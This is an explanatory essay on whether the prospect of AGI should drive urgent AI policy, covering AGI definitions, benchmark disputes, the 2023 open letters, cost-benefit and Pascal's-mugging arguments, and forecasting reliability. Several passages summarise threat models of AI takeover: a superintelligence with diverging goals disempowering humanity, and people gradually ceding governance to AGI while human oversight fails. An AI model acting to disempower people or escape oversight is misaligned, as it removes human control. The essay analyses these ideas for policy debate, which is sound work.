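# Should the prospect of AGI drive urgent AI policy, and how does the intensity of the debate affect policymaking?

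## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks. Some researchers, company heads and legislators think such a system may be close and that governments should act before it exists. Others argue that policy should respond to the harm AI systems already cause, and that talk of AGI distracts from it. The two sides have argued in public since 2023, often talking past each other, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

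A superintelligence would go further than AGI and far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do. Critics writing in Scientific American list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Hardly anyone denies that these harms occur, but people disagree about what else deserves a government's attention, and how much of it.

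### Why people looking at the same model disagree

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model yet, and within days well-informed people with access to the same published test results disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI was here. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Huang gave no definition, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still fell short of the conventional ones.

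Three definitions show how this happens. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Applying this definition requires knowing how a system performs across the whole range of paid work, which test scores show only in part. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Those scores are striking for a machine working largely alone, but they don't establish that it outperforms people at most jobs.

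In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI differently, as a system that handles mental tasks with at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weighted each at 10%. A system that scores 100% is AGI. By their scoring, GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

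A system could therefore score perfectly on nine abilities, stop at 90%, and not count as AGI, even if employers found that it could do a great deal of paid work. Another system might reach 100% and still not outperform people at most jobs, because Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. They concede that weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many and that the total can mislead.

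A third approach, from the AI researcher François Chollet, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest of his benchmarks based on this idea, a system enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 99.9% when the test software let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard procedure, which discards that reasoning after every move. So even when people agree on the definition, the answer depends on how the test is run. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, added that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

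*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested one strong claim, that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition and one sceptical position. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and skill acquisition did not. The economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the sceptical position yielded no yes-or-no verdict. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the specific verdicts do not carry over to Astra. The paper still seems right that if people are measuring different quantities, better models alone will not bring them to agreement.

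The definition of AGI matters in practice when a law or contract depends on the term, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once did. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Legislators can avoid much of the difficulty by using a measurable trigger, such as the computing power used in training or the result of a specified test. They may also have reason to act before AGI arrives, however it is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids.

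### Four claims, and three meanings of "drive"

The case for urgent policy contains four claims that both advocates and critics often run together:

- AGI may come soon.
- AGI would be dangerous.
- Government action now would help.
- That action should outrank other AI policy.

A person can consistently accept the first three and reject the last. A legislator might expect AGI within five years, think it could be catastrophic, and support mandatory safety tests. She might still spend this session on AI-enabled fraud, because victims are already coming forward, the remedies are familiar, and her committee can manage only one serious bill. She already accepts that AGI is dangerous, so to change her mind, someone would have to show her that the same months of work would achieve more on AGI than on fraud.

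Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) granted that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky while researchers cannot reliably make them pursue the goals their developers intend. But it denied that AGI was near and concluded that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Part of its evidence has held up poorly. It judged in July 2025 that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near the research ability of an ordinary technician. Anyone who now thinks AGI is closer can't simply adopt its conclusion about priorities, which depended heavily on there being plenty of time. Brookings also appealed to limited resources, but these explain only why governments must set priorities, not what those priorities should be.

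Other people think superintelligence is possible and momentous but oppose slowing down. They reject the claim that restraint would help, because China might build it first. Some decline to rank present and future problems. In 2023, Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited an AI policy working group's view that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported.

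The prospect of AGI could "drive" policy in a stronger or weaker sense. In the weakest sense, it puts AI on the agenda, so ministers hold meetings and summits that they would not otherwise have held. The philosopher Huw Price observed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that existential risk from AI was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

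In a stronger sense, the prospect of AGI drives policy by determining what the rules say. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to trigger regulation. A drafter who worries about ever more capable systems has reason to regulate by the scale of training. The European Union's AI Act instead bases many of its duties on the type of system, with stricter oversight for "high-risk" applications. This approach suits a drafter worried about how employers or police use AI.

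In the strongest sense of "drive", AGI would take priority over other problems for money, staff and legislative time. Alarm about AGI could easily get legislators to take up AI and end in a law about deepfakes. AGI would then have driven the agenda and little else. Counting speeches and hearings can show influence on the agenda, and reading a statute closely can show influence on its content. Influence on priorities is much harder to establish, because it requires knowing what legislators would otherwise have done with their time.

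### Who wants what from government

Oldenburg and Papyshev study how shared visions of technology shape politics. They sort the participants in the debate into three groups by their attitude to risk and read one manifesto-like text for each group.

*The Problem*, a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, is one statement of the case made by those who warn of existential risk. MIRI argues that a superintelligence whose goals diverge from human interests would disempower or kill everyone, either deliberately or as a side effect. It wants governments to set up an internationally coordinated "off switch" so that they can halt or strictly limit development before they lose the chance.

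Accelerationists want the state not to interfere with AI development. Their main text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem and that markets spread the benefits. They argue that regulation is itself dangerous because it delays cures and growth and may allow a rival country to take the lead. Oldenburg and Papyshev see a similar outlook in the second Trump administration's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

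In the study, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, represents the critics who put present harms first. The DAIR text used there is mostly about how to do research, and calls for working with the communities that a technology affects, paying for their labour, and the freedom to refuse to build something harmful. DAIR (2023) set out its demands on government more plainly in a statement replying to the pause letter described below. It said companies should have to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for their products' outputs. The research institute Data & Society likewise asked for binding, rights-based rules in place of industry self-regulation in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023).

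Two of the three groups, MIRI and DAIR, want regulation soon, but they disagree about what it should address. MIRI is mainly concerned with whether anyone should build certain future systems at all, and DAIR with how companies build and use current ones.

The grouping is imperfect because MIRI is near the extreme of its camp, and a single MIRI text can't represent the company heads who warn of extinction while building the systems they warn about. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest that some critical scholars regard reform as futile, which is hard to reconcile with DAIR's list of reforms. They also observe that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless the world adopts the author's remedy. They think such stories narrow the options governments consider, but acknowledge that they have not traced how the stories reach policymakers.

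### From the pause letter to late 2026

The public dispute began with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute dates the letter to 22 March 2023, though DAIR says it was published on 28 March. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also proposed more ordinary regulation, including auditing, liability for harm, and watermarks to identify synthetic media.

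The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, informally known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI posed profound risks. In the DAIR statement of 31 March, the paper's authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including one on watermarks that they had made themselves, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary minds overshadowed these proposals. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few firms.

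Two months later, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed at the launch, Goudarzi (2023) reported. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The statement gives no date for AGI, proposes no law, and does not compare the risk of extinction with discrimination or fraud by AI. In the release, the Center also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel.

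"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, nevertheless treated the dispute as one about which AI risks should come first. It called narratives of existential risk fearmongering, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price replied that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

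By late 2026 the common term had shifted from AGI to superintelligence, though expert forecasts still ranged over decades. OpenAI had dropped the planned release of Astra's successor on safety grounds. No leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement at its launch, but in late November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling again for a ban and for a pause in advanced development. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered that no superintelligence was coming and that the danger lay with the people who control the software. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who wants companies to stop training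 new frontier models at once, shared Wang's alarm but noted that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to do so. He thought it was long past time for the public debate to stop following the industry's lead.

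## The argument for acting before the system exists

Governments often regulate a technology only after it has hurt people. Anyone who wants them to act on AGI sooner than that has to explain why they shouldn't wait. The usual explanation has five steps:

1. AGI could cause an enormous loss that nobody could reverse.
2. The probability of that loss is not negligible.
3. Laws and institutions take years to build, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive.
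4. Early choices constrain later ones.
5. So governments should do something before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

Irreversibility matters because people normally learn to manage a technology by making mistakes and correcting them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model of a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down. A firm that holds back today keeps the option of stopping tomorrow if bad news arrives, an option it would lose by scaling up. Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible mistake. A more ordinary one is releasing a flawed open-source model, since, as Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the developer can't go back and fix flaws found later.

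Bengio also makes the common argument that policy work should start early because laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years to set up, perhaps decades, and nobody can predict when AGI might arrive. Even someone who thinks AGI is probably thirty years away, but can't rule out five, has a reason to start now.

Asteroid defence is a useful comparison. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the larger near-Earth objects by 2020. According to *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), the project had almost no money at first, serious work on deflecting an asteroid began only in 2015, and NASA first deflected one in 2022. It took seventeen years to get from the law to the first deflection, even though nobody disputes the physics of the danger.

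Price cites the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh for the point that decisions about a technology now can narrow the choices people have later. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on a system, a government that wants to withdraw it has to disrupt all of them, which is a reason to act early. But a badly designed early statute also creates its own agencies and lobbies and may be hard to replace, so governments have reason to be careful about what they enact.

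The five steps only support doing something, so people who accept all of them can still favor very different policies, from a research grant to a worldwide ban on training large models. To choose between such policies, a government has to compare the drawbacks of each with what it would achieve.

### A rule for when to act

Cost-benefit analysis gives a simple rule, which is to act if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

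Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, *r* is the share of that risk that the policy removes, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the policy. The expected loss without the policy is *p* × *L*, and the policy prevents *r* × *p* × *L* of it.

Suppose a licensing law for the largest AI models would cost $10 billion, and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $100 trillion. Let *p* be the probability of that catastrophe without the law. If the law removes 1% of the risk, it is worth passing once *p* exceeds 1%, because 1% of 1% of $100 trillion is $10 billion. If it removes only 0.1% of the risk, *p* has to exceed 10%.

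One legislator might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and think this law would remove a thousandth of that risk. Another might put the chance at 1% and think the law would remove a hundredth of it. Both should value the law at $10 billion, even though they disagree tenfold about how dangerous AI is.

So doubt about whether a policy works matters as much as doubt about whether AGI is coming. The probability *p* is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that catastrophe follows. Anyone who divides their estimate of either chance, or of the law's effectiveness, by ten should value the law a tenth as much. But the public dispute has mostly been about *p*.

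In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculated how much can depend on *r*. Gan considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe while delaying AI development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't overtake. The numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. In this scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if the developer gave all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total, and development can last at most 30 months. The regulator can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

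If research is somewhat more productive than this minimum, one policy that Gan studies lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. That would make *r* about 0.9, which is very effective. But if safety research achieves nothing, *r* can fall below zero, meaning that the slowdown makes catastrophe more likely. This is because a slowdown doesn't change the danger of each step to a stronger model, but it adds months in which existing models could do harm.

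Other countries could also make *r* negative. Chevalier suggests that if the United States put costly limits on AI development, countries more eager for the immediate economic gains might respond in ways that raise the risk for everyone. A government can't dismiss this possibility by pointing to how terrible the catastrophe would be, because when *r* is negative, a larger *p* or *L* makes the policy worse.

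Usually nobody knows for certain whether *r* is positive or negative. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the hypothetical law removes 1% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 1%. On average it removes 0.2%, so *p* has to exceed 5% before the law is worth its cost. If the odds were reversed, no value of *p* would justify it.

### What a year's delay costs

The alternative to passing a law this year is usually passing one later, so a government also needs to know the cost of waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law takes three years to take effect, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 15% chance within four. Even if the government starts today, the law will come too late for the first 10%. Waiting a year would leave another 5 percentage points uncovered. If catastrophe follows the arrival of AGI one time in ten, those 5 points add up to a 0.5%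 chance of catastrophe. With *L* at $100 trillion and *r* at 1%, as before, the delay costs $5 billion.

The government then has to weigh that $5 billion against what it would learn in that year. This comparison can favour waiting more than advocates of urgency tend to admit. Suppose there is a further 35% chance that AGI arrives after the fourth year. If a year of study let drafters write a law that removed 2% of the risk instead of 1%, the gain over that later period would be $35 billion, seven times the cost of the delay. Raising *r* from 1% to only about 1.15% would be enough to break even.

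An advocate of early action could answer that the government should pass the weaker law now and improve it later. That would combine early action with a better law eventually, if legislators return to it. Often they don't, because a new law creates groups with an interest in defending it and the next crisis takes up legislators' attention.

The government might also learn very little in that year. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, while the technology stays at the same scale, from learning by doing, when people scale it up and see what happens. When a government postpones a law, companies continue to build larger systems, so it is learning by doing even though it may think it is learning by waiting. Learning by doing is the riskier way to learn about something irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, adds that regulators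 often can't know in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly, or "if learning is even possible at all".

Anton Leicht's essay *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* argues for preparing now but waiting to write detailed rules for superintelligence. Leicht thinks people who draft such rules today will mostly miss the point, because they know too little about the systems, the risks, or the governments that will have to deal with them. He would rather prepare for AGI's possible effects on jobs and international stability, and make sure that officials understand the technology. On this view, competent government takes years to build, and a government can start on that without knowing what the eventual rules should say. Leicht assumes a substantial gap between the spread of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, though, and says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a very rapid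 jump from one to the other.

### Big bang, low bar

In his reply to *Nature*, Price argues that the greater the potential harm, the less evidence a government should demand before taking a risk seriously. He sums this up as "big bang, low bar".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, then gave way when NASA officials objected, one of whom asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

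NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, the physicist who wrote an appendix to the inquiry's report, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI should meet a far stricter standard than either figure. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

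Price also argues that the two sides don't bear an equal burden of proof. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that people set standards of proof according to how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency rooms tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Dismissing a real existential risk would be far worse than worrying about an imaginary one, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who want to set the risk aside, including AI experts. He thinks they should ask how likely they are to be wrong, and whether they would accept those odds.

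This seems right about attention, but it doesn't follow that governments should take costly action on equally thin evidence. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10 million, Price's upper limit, and *L* is $100 trillion. Eliminating the risk would then be worth $10 million, enough for a decent research programme but not much else. A moratorium that cost $5 trillion and halved the risk would be worth it only if *p* were above 10%, a million times Price's upper limit.

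The *Challenger* case can mislead people here because the remedy, postponing the launch, was easy and likely to work. The engineers understood how cold affected the seals, and waiting for better weather would have avoided that particular danger. The managers should have waited even if they had thought the engineers were probably wrong. With AGI, nobody has a remedy as easy and reliable as postponing a launch. Price acknowledges other differences. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and there were institutions with the authority to judge their advice, even though those institutions failed.

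Douglas's courtroom example is also a reason not to assume that the burden of proof always falls on the sceptic. If a government demands test results from AI companies and the danger proves imaginary, it has wasted some money and some engineers' time. But if it has halted AI development for a decade, people may have died for want of medicines that AI would have helped to discover. Bengio accepts that slowing down could mean finding a cure for cancer somewhat later, and thinks the extra safety would be worth it. He may be right, but Price's asymmetry alone doesn't establish this, because here either mistake would do great harm. A government considering a long halt needs good reasons to believe that the risk is large and that the halt would reduce it.

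Price recommends no particular law. He mainly asks people who work on near-term and long-term risks to stop treating each other as rivals.

### Pascal's mugging

A deeper problem with multiplying probabilities by losses is that the result depends on which losses a government counts. The invented figure of $100 trillion is modest. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. Using that figure for *L* would divide every threshold in the licensing example by 34. If a government also counts everyone who might live in the future, it can make *L* so large that almost any probability would meet the threshold.

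Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's wager that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth is worth more than the wallet. Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands the wallet over. Yudkowsky argued that someone can describe an unimaginably large reward in a few symbols, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

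Philosophers have found it hard to ignore tiny probabilities consistently. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe an unpleasant choice between "reckless" theories, which recommend giving up any certain good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of something sufficiently better, and "timid" theories, which permit turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The problem arises even without magical promises. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and relies only on realistic beliefs about how everyday acts might, with infinitesimal probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

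Critics sometimes accuse advocates of AGI policy of using a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify action. Price concedes that the worry is reasonable in general, since the same caution could keep engineers from ever approving a launch. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give for disaster are far from tiny. Bengio makes the same reply, citing a survey published in December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that the argument works even if the loss isn't infinite. Some critics say that such figures have no foundation, and even Bengio says that polls of experts can't drive policy alone.

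If the figures are even roughly right, Price and Bengio have answered the objection for *p*, but it can still apply to *r*. Suppose that *p* is 5% and that some measure removes a millionth of the risk. The measure then has a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is as small as many of the probabilities that made people uneasy. With *L* at $3,400 trillion, it would still be worth $170 million. Almost any organisation asking for money could claim to reduce the risk by a millionth, and nobody could check. A legislator should therefore ask how a policy would reduce the danger, however large the danger is.

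She can also refuse to count astronomical numbers of future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley criticise a prominent argument from longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They say the argument goes too far, because it implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for even small reductions in existential risk. A democratic government can't base its policy on that, but Shulman and Thornley think it doesn't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes. This doesn't solve the philosophical puzzle, but it gives governments a way to set *L* without letting it outweigh everything else.

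### How much would be worth spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, did such a calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the same $10 million value of a life and gives no weight to future generations. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

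In Jones's model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single extinction risk that comes at the end of a period of, say, ten years. The best share of GDP to spend each year, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. Jones first uses deliberately low numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives the share of GDP a country should spend, about 1.8%.

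The main calculation gives a much higher figure, an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP every year. It assumes a 1% risk over ten years, at most half of which spending could remove, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average optimal budget was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A column in DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones thinks could be justified.

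In a third of the simulations, though, the best amount to spend was zero. These were mostly cases in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is a tenth as large as in the main assumptions, or if the spending is a fifth as effective, the optimal budget falls to zero. Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, since nobody has measured it. He also chose the ranges from which the simulations drew their numbers, so the 65% isn't the probability that such spending is worthwhile.

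The model also assumes that more spending never raises the risk, which rules out a negative *r*. This is plausible for safety research, at least if the research doesn't also help companies build more dangerous systems, but less plausible for restrictions that another country might exploit. Jones's calculation is therefore a better argument for a large research budget than for a moratorium.

Chevalier calls Jones's central conclusion seemingly incontrovertible, but doubts that governments will follow it. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone, though people know much more about how to stop them. By her rough calculation, American spending on asteroid defence makes sense only if a life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure that Jones's approach would use. Yet in a 2023 survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do this work.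 Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or find small probabilities hard to judge. Governments also have a reason to leave the work to others, since a country that deflects an asteroid pays to protect everyone. Jones may still be right about what governments should spend, because they may be spending too little on asteroids as well.

### The right to decide

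Jones and Price treat AGI as a danger to guard against, but Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, give a reason for acting early that would hold even if AGI turned out to be safe. Seth Lazar is a philosopher and Alex Pascal a former adviser in the Biden White House. They grant that the AI systems of early 2024 were far from AGI and that existing harms were more pressing. But a few people at a few companies were already trying to build AGI, and nobody had asked the public whether it wanted them to. Lazar and Pascal call for a "democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", meaning that a democracy should decide whether to build AGI at all before working out how to make it safe.

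Lazar and Pascal worry about how people would use an AGI system that did exactly what it was told. If AGI is better than most people at most cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at governing too, including drafting rules and running public agencies. People would have good reason to hand over those tasks. They might then let it choose which tasks to pursue, and later let it set society's priorities, until elected governments had little left to decide. Lazar and Pascal don't think keeping a person nominally in charge would be enough. Decades of research on automation, they say, show that people fail as overseers when a machine does the work and they have to step in only at critical moments.

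The argument for acting early is that deciding whether to build AGI gets harder as investment grows. Lazar and Pascal argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that money determines its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline to develop a technology. But that example is less encouraging for AI, because cloning people never promised anything like the profits or military advantage that companies and governments see in AI.

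Lazar and Pascal also have to explain why AGI should need permission in advance, since democracies don't normally vote on technologies such as the smartphone before companies build them. They have to argue that AGI is exceptional, and that depends, much like the argument about catastrophe, on what AGI could do and how soon. But their argument doesn't require an estimate of *r* or a high probability of extinction. If one country's public understood the choice and voted to go ahead, that would satisfy them on the main point, though they would then want a well-funded public alternative to the private laboratories, and the vote would not bind other countries.

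In 2024, the companies building the most advanced systems expected AGI in two to five years, or between 2026 and 2029. A legislature that needed three years to bring a law into effect was already too late for the earliest of those dates.

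## How much weight forecasts of AGI can bear

A government that plans around a date for AGI, or multiplies a possible loss by its probability, relies on someone's forecast. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Some critics conclude that governments should disregard such numbers. Others reply that a government that ignores them is still acting on an assumption about the risk, which could be wrong.

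### The objection to probabilities

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against using probability estimates of AI risk. It argues that a probability must come from either a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, or a precise model. An insurer uses a reference class when it counts the accidents of drivers who resemble a new customer, and a poker player uses a model to calculate the odds of a hand. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk has neither, so every estimate is a personal judgment, and these judgments often differ by orders of magnitude.

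Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argues that neither past events nor models provide a sound basis for estimating the risk. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these precedents helps answer those questions. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need from guesses about how many calculations a human brain performs, but even a good guess would not show whether people could control it. By contrast, astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate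 to sizes nobody has observed.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model of AI catastrophe by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. If there are four layers and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 0.01%. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 90% each about 66%. Estimates between 10% and 90% for each layer can therefore produce forecasts that differ by a factor of thousands. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, but a rushed race between companies might weaken several at once. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no view about any of them should think disaster more likely than it first appears.

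Published estimates of the chance of AI "doom" vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction from AI this century at about 10%. In March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, implied about 3%. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating the chance of any of them.

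The most careful forecasting exercise Narayanan and Kapoor know of is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. Few people changed their minds, though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

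A good record on questions such as elections may not show which forecasters to trust about AGI. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that superforecasters earn their reputations on short-range questions with many precedents, and AI catastrophe is not that kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting scores barely register large errors about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the exact probability of an event, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and by less than a percentage point each time. Under logarithmic scoring, a standard way to grade forecasts, her average score is worse by only about 0.0001, which luck can easily hide. It would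 take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. With the Brier score, another common method, it would take about a trillion.

Logarithmic scoring also sets no limit on the penalty for underestimating a risk, so a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong can never recover. Someone who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to say 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this inflates estimates, and that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

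They object to how governments use probability estimates, though they don't deny that a unique event can have a probability. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a minister who acts on a forecaster's hunch has no explanation to offer the people who lose by it.

### Deciding without a reliable number

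Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can check who predicted AI progress well. This is a good argument for forecasting AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It doesn't do much to support forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

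In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader found this point weaker, asking how they can be confident which way a policy would move the risk if nobody can estimate it. They could answer that an argument about causes can show the direction of an effect without measuring its size. But advocates of restriction can use the same kind of argument, so the debate would then depend on whose account of the causes is better.

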